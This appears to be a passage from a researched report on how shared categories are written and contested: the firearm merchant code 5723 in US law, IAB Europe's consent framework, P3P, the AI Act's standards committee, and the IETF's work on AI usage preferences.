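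The big card networks said they would adopt the new code for firearm sales. ISO published it in February 2023, according to Payments Dive, and American Rifleman's *Credit Cards Implement Category Code For Firearm Sales* (2023) told gun owners to expect it from 1 April. But state legislators had begun writing bills against it. On 9 March American Express, Mastercard and Visa announced a pause, and Discover backed off that month too. West Virginia's governor signed a ban on the code on 11 March, and six more states had passed restrictions by mid-June.

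Payments Dive reports that Brady, a gun-control group, proposed California's law to its sponsor, while the National Shooting Sports Foundation (NSSF), the gun industry's trade association, suggested bans on the code to lawmakers elsewhere. California's law, passed in September 2023, gave the networks until July 2024 to make the code available and processors until 1 May 2025 to assign it. Colorado and New York then passed similar laws with the same final deadline, so no state required shops to have the code until more than two and a half years after ISO approved it.

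The Congressional Sportsmen's Foundation, a hunting group that opposes code 5723, reports in *Merchant Category Codes & Firearm Purchases* that twenty states now ban the code and three require it. Arkansas adopted its ban in April 2025. Its law also forbids merchants from assigning the code to gun purchases (Orrick, 2025). Arizona Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed bans in 2025 and again in May 2026.

### What each side hopes or fears

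Supporters of a gun code want banks to notice dangerous patterns, such as a customer with little history of buying guns who suddenly spends heavily at several gun shops. Phil Ting, who sponsored California's law, told Lieb that without one, "You couldn't tell if they were soccer balls or golf balls or basketballs." A bank that noticed such a pattern could report it to the US Treasury, as banks already do with suspected money laundering, and the police could investigate.

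Their main example is the gunman who killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016. Maxine Waters said in the House debate of July 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026) that he had opened six new card accounts in eight months and spent more than $26,000 on guns, ammunition and other equipment shortly before the attack. He normally spent about $1,500 a month. He had also searched online for "why banks stop your purchases".

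Waters acknowledged that nobody knows whether a code would have stopped him. His spending had jumped to many times its usual level, which a bank could have noticed without knowing what kind of shops he used. A gun code would have given the bank a better reason to report it. But banks filed more than 1.8 million reports of suspicious activity in 2022, and only about 4 percent of such reports lead to law enforcement follow-up, according to figures from a bank trade group that Lieb cites.

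In her veto message, Governor Hobbs defended the codes for a different reason, calling them "vital tools" against gun trafficking to international criminal groups, as Fischer reported in *Gov. Hobbs vetoes legislation supporters say would protect 2nd Amdt. rights* (2026). Police investigating such trafficking could benefit from the code even if no bank had spotted the buyer beforehand.

Opponents see the code as a way around federal limits on gun registries. NRA-ILA says that collecting the data "amounts to surveillance and registration of law-abiding gun owners". It points out that nobody has defined a suspicious purchase and that people who buy guns from shops already go through a federal background check. Wendy Rogers, who sponsored the Arizona bill, feared that a bank might close a customer's account after learning of a gun purchase.

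Opponents also argue that the code can't serve its purpose. NSSF's *Second Amendment Privacy Act* says the code can't distinguish a firearm from a hunting jacket. The Congressional Sportsmen's Foundation quotes a California Senate committee's analysis, which said the claim that codes could prevent gun violence seemed "specious" because the state already records gun and ammunition purchases.

The code can consistently be called both useless and dangerous, because a crude signal can be weak evidence against any one customer and still affect many of them. In a hypothetical example, ten million people use cards at gun shops in a year, and ten of them are planning an attack. A bank's software flags five of those ten and one in a thousand of the others, so only five of its roughly 10,000 alerts are correct. If the police can check alerts quickly and discreetly, that might be worth doing to prevent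 a massacre. If banks respond by refusing cards or closing accounts, they harm thousands of innocent people for each attack prevented.

Representative Maxwell Frost asked in the House why supporters of the proposed ban weren't also trying to abolish the codes for pharmacies, liquor stores and casinos. They mostly replied that the Constitution protects buying guns. This is an argument for treating gun shops differently, but it doesn't address his point that existing codes already reveal sensitive purchases.

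### One code, different meanings by state

Bank of America uses code 5723 only where the law requires it, so its merchants in the 27 states without a law on the code don't receive it, just as in states that ban it. The three states that require the code also differ on which shops need it. California and Colorado require it for shops whose biggest line of business is guns, accessories and ammunition. New York also requires it for any shop that sells ammunition, however little.

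Under Bank of America's rules, two shops could therefore have these codes:

| Shop | New York | California | Pennsylvania (no law) | Texas (ban) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of sales from guns and ammunition | 5723 | 5723 | Sporting goods or similar | Sporting goods or similar |
| 10% from guns and ammunition, the rest from fishing tackle | 5723 | Sporting goods | Sporting goods | Sporting goods |

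If Maya's firm blocks 5723 on its agent card, the agent can't buy a fishing rod from the second shop in New York. If the shop moves to California, the agent can buy ammunition there despite the block. In Texas, the firm can block gun shops only by also blocking sporting goods stores or by listing gun shops by name.

A seller at a gun show may need a temporary code that differs from the one it uses at home. For online sales, Bank of America considers where the company is based and where it makes most of its sales. An agent in New York could therefore order the same ammunition from two websites, only one of which has the gun code. ISO gives the code a single definition, but Maya's firm would have to know state law and each shop's business to predict which purchases its rule would block.

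### Congress and the list

On 14 July 2026 the House passed H.R. 1181, the Protecting Privacy in Purchases Act, by 221 votes to 201. One Republican voted against it and five Democrats voted for it, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of July 14, 2026* (2026). The bill would bar payment networks from requiring a code that identifies gun retailers and bar processors from assigning one.

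The federal bill would also override every state law on how companies assign or use such codes. As written, it would end California's requirement but also replace the state bans. West Virginia lets customers and shops sue for damages, whereas the federal bill leaves enforcement to the Attorney General, who would have to give a company 30 days to correct a violation before going to court. Democrats tried to save the state laws with an amendment, but the House Rules Committee voted 8 to 4 against allowing it on the floor (House Rules Committee, *H.R. 1181*, 2026).

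Frost had introduced the opposite bill in January. *H.R. 7133* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would stop states from banning any merchant code that ISO creates. It would give much more weight to the decisions of ISO, a private standards body that American voters don't elect. Riley Moore, the sponsor of H.R. 1181, complained about something similar when he called ISO "faceless" and "unaccountable".

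The Senate had not passed either bill by early December 2026, and both will lapse if it doesn't act before this Congress ends in January 2027. H.R. 1181's prospects in the next Congress look poor, since NRA-ILA wrote after November's elections that "anti-gun forces" had won control of both chambers.

### What a category makes possible

Creating the gun code made it practical to require banks to report or refuse purchases, though the code itself required neither. That was enough to divide state legislatures largely along party lines. Keeping gun shops under sporting goods was also a political choice, because it left banks and card companies without an easy way to treat gun shops differently from other sporting goods stores.

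Banks could do some monitoring before ISO approved the code. In the House debate, Jim Jordan described a January 2021 email in which the FBI asked Bank of America for card purchases in Washington on certain dates and for any past purchases related to weapons. A bank can also search for shops by name, and H.R. 1181 wouldn't clearly prevent that, since it defines a merchant category code as one issued by ISO. Utah's ban, by contrast, also forbids financial companies to classify gun retailers separately in any other way.

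But a search by name takes work, and each bank has to decide which shops to include. With a shared code, a bank or card company can automatically apply the same rule to thousands of shops. This makes shared categories attractive for controlling agents, including in ways an agent's user would object to. If a common vocabulary for agents had a category for job applications, Maya could use it to make her agent ask before applying anywhere in her name. Her employer could use the same category to stop the agent on her work computer from applying to competitors, and to keep a list of employees whose agents had tried.

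## Standards capture: advertising consent purposes and AI Act standards

The gun code exists because a bank and its allies pressed ISO for it over the industry's objections. More often, the companies that will use a list write it themselves. They may write it well, but they may also favor themselves at other people's expense, which is the worry behind standards capture.

Companies with a stake in a standard can write it without capturing it. Screw manufacturers usually write the standard for screw threads, but they suffer along with their customers if the screws don't fit. An advertising company that writes a vague consent purpose can gain from the vagueness while the people whose data it collects are harmed. Counting the companies that helped write a standard therefore can't prove capture. Four questions give a better indication of whether capture occurred, and the answers can also show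 that it didn't.

| Question | Suggests capture | Suggests its absence |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays to take part? | Fees and travel keep affected groups away | Someone funds those groups to attend |
| Who votes and edits? | One interest can carry a vote or writes most drafts | Several interests have to agree, and share the drafting |
| Whose objections change the text? | Only those of the companies that will use it | Outsiders win changes that those companies opposed |
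| Who bears the result? | People with no say in the text | The authors, along with everyone else |

The question about objections is the most informative because it concerns the text itself, while the questions about money and votes only help identify who had a chance to influence the text.

### Eleven purposes for advertising

Many European cookie banners use a list of purposes from IAB Europe, the trade association for digital advertising. The list is part of the Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF), which IAB Europe launched in March 2018 so that the industry could keep operating under EU privacy law, according to Taylor Wessing's *What is the TCF?* The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect two months later. The TCF is a de facto standard, widely adopted without formal approval.

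Under the framework, a company needs a legal basis for each purpose. If that basis is consent, the company has to wait until the visitor opts in, but if it is "legitimate interest", the company may go ahead unless the visitor objects. *Summary of Purposes/Features*, a guide from the consent-banner supplier Didomi, covers the version that took effect in November 2023. The table compares that version with the previous one.

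| Purpose | Before November 2023 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Store and/or access information on a device | Consent | Consent |
| 2. Use limited data to select advertising | Either | Either |
| 3. Create profiles for personalised advertising | Either | Consent |
| 4. Use profiles to select personalised advertising | Either | Consent |
| 5. Create profiles to personalise content | Either | Consent |
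| 6. Use profiles to select personalised content | Either | Consent |
| 7. Measure advertising performance | Either | Either |
| 8. Measure content performance | Either | Either |
| 9. Understand audiences through statistics or combined data | Either | Either |
| 10. Develop and improve services | Either | Either |
| 11. Use limited data to select content | Not on the list | Either |

The list of purposes follows the steps of the advertising business: building a profile, using it, and measuring the result. It doesn't distinguish ads by subject, so someone who would accept personalised ads for shoes but not for gambling has to give the same answer to both. Visitors have finer control over who receives their data, because they can refuse individual companies.

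### How a choice becomes a string

Suppose Maya opens a Belgian newspaper's website on holiday and accepts only purposes 1, 2 and 7.

1. The software behind the banner, called a consent management platform, records her consent as 24 bits, one for each of the 11 purposes and 13 spare. A 1 means that she accepted.

$$110000100000000000000000$$

2. The platform adds the date, the version of the list and a bit for each company. It then converts everything into a line of letters and digits called the TC string. Those 24 bits alone would become "wgAA".
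3. The website stores the string on her device and includes it when it auctions advertising space on the page.
4. Each company that receives the string decodes it, then checks the bits for its purposes and the bit for itself.

Google bids and passes requests to other bidders according to what the consent string permits. Its rules are stricter than IAB Europe's in some cases. Google's *Transparency and Consent Framework v2.0 Policies* lists the company as both a recipient of the strings and a supplier of the banner software that writes them.

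A recipient can't tell from the string whether Maya made those choices. *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2020) tested European websites that used an early version of the framework and found 141 that registered consent before the visitor had chosen anything, and 27 that stored consent after an explicit refusal. On those sites, even companies that followed the string would have acted without the visitor's consent.

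### The Belgian case

After complaints from privacy campaigners, Belgium's data protection authority ruled against IAB Europe in February 2022. It found that the TC string was personal data, that IAB Europe shared legal responsibility for it, and that the banners described the purposes too vaguely for visitors to understand. The authority fined IAB Europe €250,000 and ordered it to bar participants from relying on legitimate interest.

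IAB Europe (2023) objected that it managed the framework but did not process the data itself, and that the regulator had examined only the framework's minimum requirements. It appealed to the Market Court, part of the Brussels Court of Appeal, which sent questions to the EU Court of Justice.

In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled, in case C-604/22, that the string is personal data if someone can reasonably link it to a person, for example through an IP address. It also found that IAB Europe can share responsibility for how its members record users' choices, because it sets binding rules for doing so and can suspend members who break them. That responsibility doesn't automatically extend to what companies later do with the data.

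In May 2025, the Market Court annulled the regulator's decision for procedural faults but reached the same conclusions about the string and kept the fine. It rejected the regulator's broader finding that IAB Europe was also responsible for the advertising auctions. For anyone planning a vocabulary for agents, the European rulings mean that an organization can become legally responsible for permission records it never handles if it dictates how others must make them.

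IAB Europe made its largest changes before the court proceedings had ended. The November 2023 version removed legitimate interest as a legal basis for purposes 3 to 6, which all involve profiles. IAB Europe's *FAQ TCF v2.2* (2023) also covers the new purpose 11, rewritten descriptions with illustrations, and a requirement that banners show the total number of companies. Legitimate interest remains available for six of the eleven purposes, though the regulator had wanted it removed from all of them.

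In June 2024 IAB Europe updated the framework again to reflect the Court of Justice's ruling, according to Marfeel's *Legitimate Interest Assessment on TCF String*. The update added a "special purpose", which visitors can't refuse through the banner, for saving and passing on their privacy choices. The next version, mandatory from 1 March 2026 according to Google's *Publisher integration with the IAB Europe TCF*, requires the string to record which companies the banner showed.

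The framework looks captured on most of the four questions. Advertising and publishing companies pay to take part and govern the list, while website visitors have no vote and bear much of the harm when a purpose is vague. IAB Europe's *Transparency & Consent Framework* (2025) forbids participants from modifying their implementation unless its rules allow it, so a newspaper can't add a purpose for political advertising that every other company would have to respect. Outsiders got the text changed, but only with a regulator's order.

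### P3P: a broader list that failed

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes web standards, had already tried a different approach. Its Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), completed in 2002, let a website publish its privacy policy in a form that software could read, so that a browser could compare the policy with the user's settings. Privacy researchers worked on P3P alongside companies. It listed 12 purposes, including a separate one for telemarketing, and six kinds of recipient.

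Internet Explorer, the main browser to use P3P, blocked some cookies from outside companies unless they came with a short code describing an acceptable policy. This encouraged websites to send a code, but they had little reason to make it accurate because nobody routinely checked.

*Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) collected P3P codes from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176. Thousands of sites had copied the same invalid code from advice on how to stop Internet Explorer blocking their cookies. Google later sent a sentence stating that it was not a P3P policy instead of a code. The browser still accepted Google's cookies because it ignored codes it didn't recognize.

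Few other browsers adopted P3P, Microsoft dropped it in Windows 10, and the W3C declared it obsolete in 2018. Its categories were in some ways better for users than IAB Europe's. They failed because websites labeled their own conduct and faced little penalty for false labels. The same weakness produced doubtful "treatment" requests in American health care.

### Who writes the AI Act's standards

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but leaves much of the detail to standards. If a company follows a standard that the European Commission has approved, authorities presume it complies with the corresponding part of the law. In 2023 the Commission asked two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards, and their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) does the work. The standards define terms such as "risk"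 that determine what companies have to do, although they aren't permission lists.

CEN and CENELEC don't publish the membership of their committee, JTC 21. For its study *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21 and added others from posts and conference pages, finding 143 people in total.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
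|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together make up 55 percent. The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't confirm everyone's membership and that some members don't mention it online. The Commission put the true number at more than 200. If there were exactly 200 members and the researchers classified their 143 correctly, 57 were missing, and the share of corporations and consultancies could be anywhere in this range:

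$$\frac{78}{200} = 39\% \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{78 + 57}{200} = 67.5\%$$

The European Commission accepted in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry had a majority, and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. The committee then ran its own survey. The Commission said in a later reply that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts.

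This count seems to contradict the study's, but both may be right. If many consultants described themselves as independent, the study's figures would put industry's share at only 38 percent. It matters whom the consultants work for, but they don't have to disclose their clients publicly. The survey results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders can't check how the survey classified the consultants.

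Votes on the drafts matter more than attendance, and national delegations cast them. Companies can join the national committees that instruct these delegations. Kroet (2025), in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, gives the study's figures for the corporate share of three such committees: 56 percent in France, 50 percent in the UK and 58 percent in the Netherlands. A company with offices in several countries can join several committees. One anonymous expert told the researchers that people from seven countries had voiced similar views and turned out to "have the same line manager". A former consumer representative also described colleagues from one company supporting each other across delegations.

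### A dispute over the word "risk"

The strongest evidence against capture comes from JTC 21's work on quality management. An expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies wanted Europe to use an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also editing the committee's work on quality management.

ISO/IEC 42001 covers risk to an organization, whereas the AI Act covers risk to people's health, safety and rights. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects disabled applicants and few of them sue, the risk to the employer might be small even though the risk to the applicants is large. The European Commission ruled the standard unsuitable for this part of the law, and the committee went through it line by line to decide where to depart from it.

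The result was a separate European standard, EN 18286. The working group unanimously agreed on the draft in October 2025. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), an organization representing small businesses led the group, and ANEC, which represents consumers, contributed from the beginning. The large companies' preferred text was not adopted, which is hard to explain if they controlled the committee.

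The dispute delayed the work by more than a year. Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected, without offering proof, that large companies wanted the delay. EN 18286 gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It was the first standard written for the act to do so. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) described it as one of the first parts of a set that will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

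*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU moved the main deadline for standalone high-risk systems back by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The Commission had proposed a delay partly because the standards weren't ready. The committee's slowness therefore gave companies more time, whether or not any of them caused the delay in the standards.

The advertising framework, P3P and the AI Act's standards divide the five roles as follows.

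| Role | TCF | P3P | AI Act standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the list | IAB Europe | A W3C working group | JTC 21 |
| Assigning | Each company declares its purposes | Each website described its own policy | Usually the company that supplies the AI system |
| Setting the rule | The visitor, within EU law | The user, through browser settings | EU law |
| Enforcing | Companies that receive the string, IAB Europe and privacy regulators | The browser | National authorities |
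| Changing the list | IAB Europe, sometimes under a regulator's order | The W3C | JTC 21, with review by the Commission |

### The case for industry authorship

Supporters of letting industry write standards argue that companies know how their systems work. Few outsiders could say, for instance, which records an AI system can keep. The European Commission makes this argument for JTC 21 and adds that companies will be the standards' main users. But the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 shows that experts can write a competent standard for the wrong goal, since their technical knowledge didn't help them decide whose risk should count.

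They also argue that industry works faster. IAB Europe had a framework ready before GDPR took effect, and it brought in the November 2023 version about six months after announcing it. The first AI Act standard took almost three and a half years from the Commission's request to legal effect. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because JTC 21 has a harder task. It also includes many companies, so industry may be fast mainly when it doesn't need anyone else's agreement.

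Adoption is the best argument of the three. Advertising companies used IAB Europe's list, while most browsers ignored the W3C's. Companies are more likely to adopt categories that fit their existing software, but advertising companies also had other reasons to use the TCF. They risked fines under GDPR, and Google made some of its business depend on the TCF's consent string. CPT, the doctors' billing codes, also spread because Medicare required it. These cases suggest that a list written by others could spread too if a law or a large customer made companies use it.

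### Safeguards and their effects

Balance rules limit the influence of any one interest, as the US criteria for financial-data standard setters did. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the European Commission to apply similar rules to JTC 21, based on those for its own expert groups. The Commission replied that its ban on conflicts of interest would exclude every company that supplies AI systems. That is a good reason to reject the ban, but experts could disclose their employers and clients without having to leave. The Commission could not currently check compliance with a balance rule, because it can see only which national body appointed each expert.

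Another safeguard is to fund groups that couldn't otherwise attend standards meetings. The EU gives four organizations, representing consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment, a total of about €4.2 million a year for standards work on all subjects. A Commission evaluation found that their participation had grown, and ANEC, the consumer organization, now has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. But the four organizations can't vote, and nobody has published a count of how often their objections change a draft.

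Appeals can come too late to prevent harm. EU governments and the European Parliament can object to an AI standard after the Commission approves it, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw it. Members of the public can comment on a draft beforehand, but they can't file this kind of objection. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to let delayed drafts skip the final vote if countries had supported them at the comment stage, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which a trade union confederation helps to produce. The two organizations also asked for small drafting groups to finish the six most delayed drafts. Some of the committee's experts raised concerns, since both measures saved time by reducing the usual scrutiny.

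Open licensing lets people read the rules that affect them. In March 2024, the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in free access to approved European standards, in a case brought by the nonprofit Public.Resource.Org. The Commission considers that this doesn't extend to drafts or minutes. In February 2026, while the German standards body DIN was asking for comments on the draft of EN 18286, it offered copies from €149.80 (DIN, 2026). Free access doesn't guarantee a say in the rules, since website visitors can read IAB Europe's purposes for free but have no vote on them.

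Review by a regulator has the clearest record. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials examined all the draft AI standards and found problems with their scope and level of detail. Commission officials also observe the committee's meetings. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), which resulted from a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, found no maladministration and called the Commission's review of the standards meaningful. The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to press standards bodies for more transparency.

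Reviewers can check a standard against a law only if the law is specific enough. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) therefore proposes that the EU check new laws before passing them, so that they don't delegate lawmaking to standards bodies. The Commission could reject ISO/IEC 42001 because the AI Act specified whose risk mattered. If the act had left "risk" undefined, the international standard might have supplied the definition.

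European safeguards also don't extend beyond European committees. According to ETUC, ISO and its partner body IEC plan to add terms for agentic AI to their standard on AI vocabulary. The organizations that the EU funds to attend JTC 21 have no automatic right to join the international committee. When that committee met in Sydney in October 2025, none of the newsletter's contributors could attend in person, so they reported its decisions from the meeting documents.

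## AI usage preferences at the IETF: defining purposes by consensus

Joining a debate is easier at the IETF, the body that standardized OAuth. Anyone can join its mailing lists for free, and its working groups adopt text by rough consensus, as judged by their chairs, rather than by vote. Since January 2025, its AI Preferences group (AIPREF) has been trying to define the purposes for which AI systems use online content, so that websites can state in machine-readable form which ones they accept or refuse.

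A site can use the vocabulary to state preferences but not to enforce them. The vocabulary also covers only the use of the site's content, so it excludes most of what an agent might do there.

The AIPREF group grew out of a workshop in September 2024. Nottingham and Krishnan, who now chair the group, explain in *IAB AI-CONTROL Workshop Report* (2025) that most publishers hadn't foreseen that AI companies would train models on their pages. The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose models to respect copyright holders' machine-readable refusals. The group chose its original target of August 2025 with the act's timetable in mind, according to *Divergent Mechanisms Elusive Vocabularies* (2026), an Open Future brief whose author also co-edits the group's vocabulary.

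### What one line covers

Websites already use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away from some or all of their pages. The file lists each crawler by name. OpenAI, for example, has one crawler for training and another for search, so a site can refuse the training crawler and admit the search crawler. Martin Thomson, who edits the vocabulary, points out in *aipref update* that site owners therefore have to know every crawler and its purpose, and that new ones appear all the time.

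AIPREF's vocabulary names the purpose instead. Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, a draft dated 19 August, define two categories:

- **AI model training** (`train-ai`) means using content to change the learned parameters of a model that generates text, images or other synthetic content.
- **Search** (`search`) means using content in an application whose main purpose is to direct people to the original. The results have to link to it, and any excerpts have to help people judge its relevance. Summaries don't count as search.

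Suppose a travel site attaches this line to its pages:

`train-ai=n, search=y`

Maya asks her agent which Lisbon museums open on Mondays, and the agent fetches a page from the site to find out.

| What happens | The site's preference |
|---|---|
| The agent fetches the page | None; robots.txt deals with access |
| It shows Maya a link and a short excerpt | Allowed, if the agent counts as a search application |
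| It writes an answer based on the page | Unknown |
| The AI company later trains its next chatbot on the page | Disallowed |
| The agent fills in the site's booking form | None; the vocabulary doesn't cover it |

The third row describes what Maya asked for, and the line doesn't express a preference about it. The draft lets the recipient choose a default for unknown preferences and doesn't recommend one. If the site's owner wrote the line because AI answers were drawing visitors away from her site, she hasn't yet objected to them in a way the agent can read.

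The line can also fail for smaller reasons. If she writes `Train-AI=n`, the capital letters make the whole line invalid and all her preferences become unknown. If she adds a label from another vocabulary, software that follows the draft must ignore it.

Several people may attach preferences to the same content. A newspaper might allow training on its website while a photographer refuses it in the data embedded in a picture. Unless the recipient has another way to resolve the conflict, the strictest preference applies:

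$$\text{result} = \max(p_1, \dots, p_n), \qquad \text{unknown} < \text{allowed} < \text{disallowed}$$

A contract can override the result, so an AI company that has bought a license to the picture could still train on it.

Keller and Thomson state that "preferences are not a security mechanism" and leave recipients to decide whether to follow them. Websites also have little chance of catching a company that ignores their preferences. As Thomson explains in *aipref update*, a site can notice when a crawler requests a page that robots.txt disallows, but it can't see what a company does with a page after crawling it.

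### The nested list and the failed last call

The group has changed its categories repeatedly.

| Date | Categories in the draft or proposal |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Automated processing, which contained AI training (with generative AI training inside it), AI use, and search |
| September 2025 | The same, without AI use |
| October 2025 | Foundation model production; AI output, with search inside it; a catch-all category still in dispute |
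| March 2026 | AI output and the special terms for search removed |
| August 2026 | AI model training; search |

In the July 2025 draft, "AI use" meant giving content to a trained model as input, as Maya's agent does with the travel page. Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) records the dispute over this category. Supporters argued that publishers wanted to control such uses and expected them to be central to new business models. Opponents thought the category was too broad, since it could cover a blind reader's software describing a photograph, and feared that governments would turn a voluntary preference into a legal duty.

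Open Future thought this fear was overstated, because the EU's code of practice for AI companies mentions robots.txt only in connection with training. It did accept that the category could give publishers more control than copyright law ever had. The chairs had ruled that the subject was within the group's remit, but on 8 August they told the editors to remove the term because they saw no path to agreement.

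In September 2025 the chairs issued a last call, the final request for objections before a group sends its work onward, but it failed. The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) singles out the objection that AI is a technique and not a purpose. On this view, a publisher refusing "AI" is something like a publisher refusing the Python programming language. Search engines use AI at many stages even when the user sees only a list of links, so a broad refusal could accidentally remove a site from search results.

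The objection works well against categories such as "AI use", but it doesn't answer the publishers' complaint. They mostly object to answers that replace visits to their sites, and would object just as much if someone produced those answers without AI. The IETF's *AI Preferences*, the chairs' slides for a meeting in Montreal that November, says that many people had joined since the spring and that the disagreements were stronger than anyone had realized. The chairs moved the deadline to August 2026.

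### Zürich: from inputs to outputs

At a meeting in Zürich that began on 30 September 2025, companies that build AI and also run search engines proposed defining categories by what a system shows people rather than by what it takes in. Microsoft had written one such proposal. Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* reports that the resulting "AI output" category covered any use of content in what an AI system presents to its clients, and that "search" was the part of AI output that contained a link and only word-for-word excerpts.

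A publisher could refuse AI summaries and still appear in a list of links, while a search company could process pages internally however it liked. In exchange, publishers gave up the chance to object to uses they couldn't see.

The search companies also won permission to train. One of their representatives confirmed that ordinary search depends heavily on training models with the pages in the index, so the company couldn't comply if a site allowed search but refused all training. The August 2026 draft keeps this permission but limits it to models used exclusively for search. A company that trains a ranking model on the travel site's pages respects `train-ai=n, search=y`. If it then uses the same model to write summaries, it violates that preference, and the site has no obvious way to find out.

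People disagreed so much over the meaning of "search" that they called the category "Lederhosen" during the meeting. They also couldn't agree on whether output for "automated clients" should count. If only output for humans counted, a search company could send Maya's agent a full summary of a page whose owner had refused AI output, and the agent could pass it on to her. If output for software counted too, the group would have to decide which exchanges between programs were internal and which were output.

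The definition also exempted content "directly provided as inputs". The museum's preference applies if Maya's agent finds a museum brochure online by itself, but not if she uploads the brochure and asks for a summary. Pasting a link and telling the agent to read it resembles both cases. In April 2026 some participants worried that people would use pasted links to get around a site's controls, and the group was still debating what a user "directly provides" in September.

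### Taking terms out again

The Zürich proposal soon lost support. The IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), an AI-generated account of two sessions in Montreal that November, reports that the group agreed to separate search from AI output. Many people had found it confusing to treat search as a kind of AI output. Nesting also meant that a site refusing the larger category could end up refusing search too. Separating the two kept publishers from disappearing from search results and search engines from losing pages. However, sites that wanted to refuse everything would have to refuse each category separately.

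Most of the second session concerned "automated processing", the catch-all category. Critics objected that it would cover screen readers, captioning, translation and research, much of which involves no AI. They compared it to copyright holders blocking books in formats for blind people, which an international treaty now prevents. Defenders replied that sites often can't tell who is crawling them or why, so they need a way to refuse uses they haven't thought of. One argued that if the group didn't define such a category, policymakers would get somebody else to do it.

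Participants reached no consensus, and the chairs expected to remove both this category and AI output. By March 2026 the editors had taken out the contested terms. The IETF's *Session Summary* (2026), also AI-generated, says that the Zürich proposal "fell apart under scrutiny" and that the chairs now wanted a "minimum viable product". Participants still worried that a search engine might require sites to accept AI training before listing them.

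A hypothetical example shows why this kind of bundling worries publishers. A travel site gets 10,000 visits a month from a search engine, and AI summaries at the top of the results reduce this to 7,000. If the site can refuse the summaries and stay in the search results, it gets its 10,000 visits back. If it has to accept or refuse the whole service, it accepts, because 7,000 visits are better than none. A preference for search alone would help only if the search company agreed to respect it.

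The group restored search in April, at a three-day meeting described in the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026). It also chose between two definitions of training. The narrower one covered models designed to generate content, leaving out simple classifiers such as spam filters, while the broader one covered any AI model. Most people at the meeting preferred the broader definition, partly because a company could train a model for a harmless purpose and later use it to generate text.

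The August draft is narrower again, but it avoids that problem because it goes by what a model "is used" for rather than what its developer designed it to do. A site that refuses training no longer prevents its pages from being used to train a spam filter, as it would have under the April draft. This helps security researchers and does little harm to publishers, since a spam filter doesn't compete with a travel guide.

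Publishers also asked in April for a category covering retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up pages and uses them to write an answer. They presented figures indicating that crawling for this purpose was replacing search traffic, and complained of "Frankenstein recipes" that mixed several sources under a publisher's name. One opponent answered that controlling what people do with published information conflicts with the basic bargain of the open web. Participants left a few volunteers to draft the category.

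Keller and Thomson's August draft opens with a warning that its contents "DO NOT REFLECT CONSENSUS", in whole or in part. The same warning appeared in April in their *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2026). The group met again in late August, and the editors published another version on 14 September. AI観測ラボ's *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026), a Japanese guide from late October, describes the current work as distinguishing between training, search and AI answers. This is weak evidence that the missing category has returned, and people were still arguing about it in November.

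### EFF's objection and the publishers' case

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, opposes much of this project. Writing for the EFF, Noble (2026) argues in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* that journalists, archivists and researchers depend on automated access to public websites. She accepts that AI crawlers can overload a site and that publishers have reason to fear for their income, but she thinks technical standards should stay neutral. She argues that these proposals would give websites "veto power" over archiving, accessibility tools and investigations of governments.

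Her article also attacks a separate IETF group working on ways to identify crawlers cryptographically. The charge of a veto fits that work better, since a site that can identify crawlers can block them. A preference doesn't block anything, though it could still deter cautious institutions and might acquire legal force in some countries, as Noble says.

In its 2025 draft, the group tried to reassure those institutions by listing reasons for ignoring a preference, including research, preservation and accessibility. Some participants wanted to keep the list because libraries and universities tend to avoid legal risk. Others thought that it was not the IETF's role to make such exceptions, or that the text relied too much on American ideas of fair use. The August 2026 draft drops the list and states only that following a preference is outside its scope, which university lawyers may find less reassuring.

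Publishers deny that they are targeting accessibility, and one of their defenders said in Montreal that publishers have an interest in it too. Their main grievance is with companies that control access to readers. News/Media Alliance, an American publishers' association, has criticized Google for tying a site's appearance in search to its appearance in AI features, which the association says sharply reduces visits.

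EFF and the publishers can both be right, because an AI description for a blind reader and an AI answer that replaces a visit to the site may use the same page in the same way. A single "AI output" category would treat them alike. Splitting the category by the user's need would require someone to verify that need, which is about as hard as checking whether a request for medical records is really for treatment.

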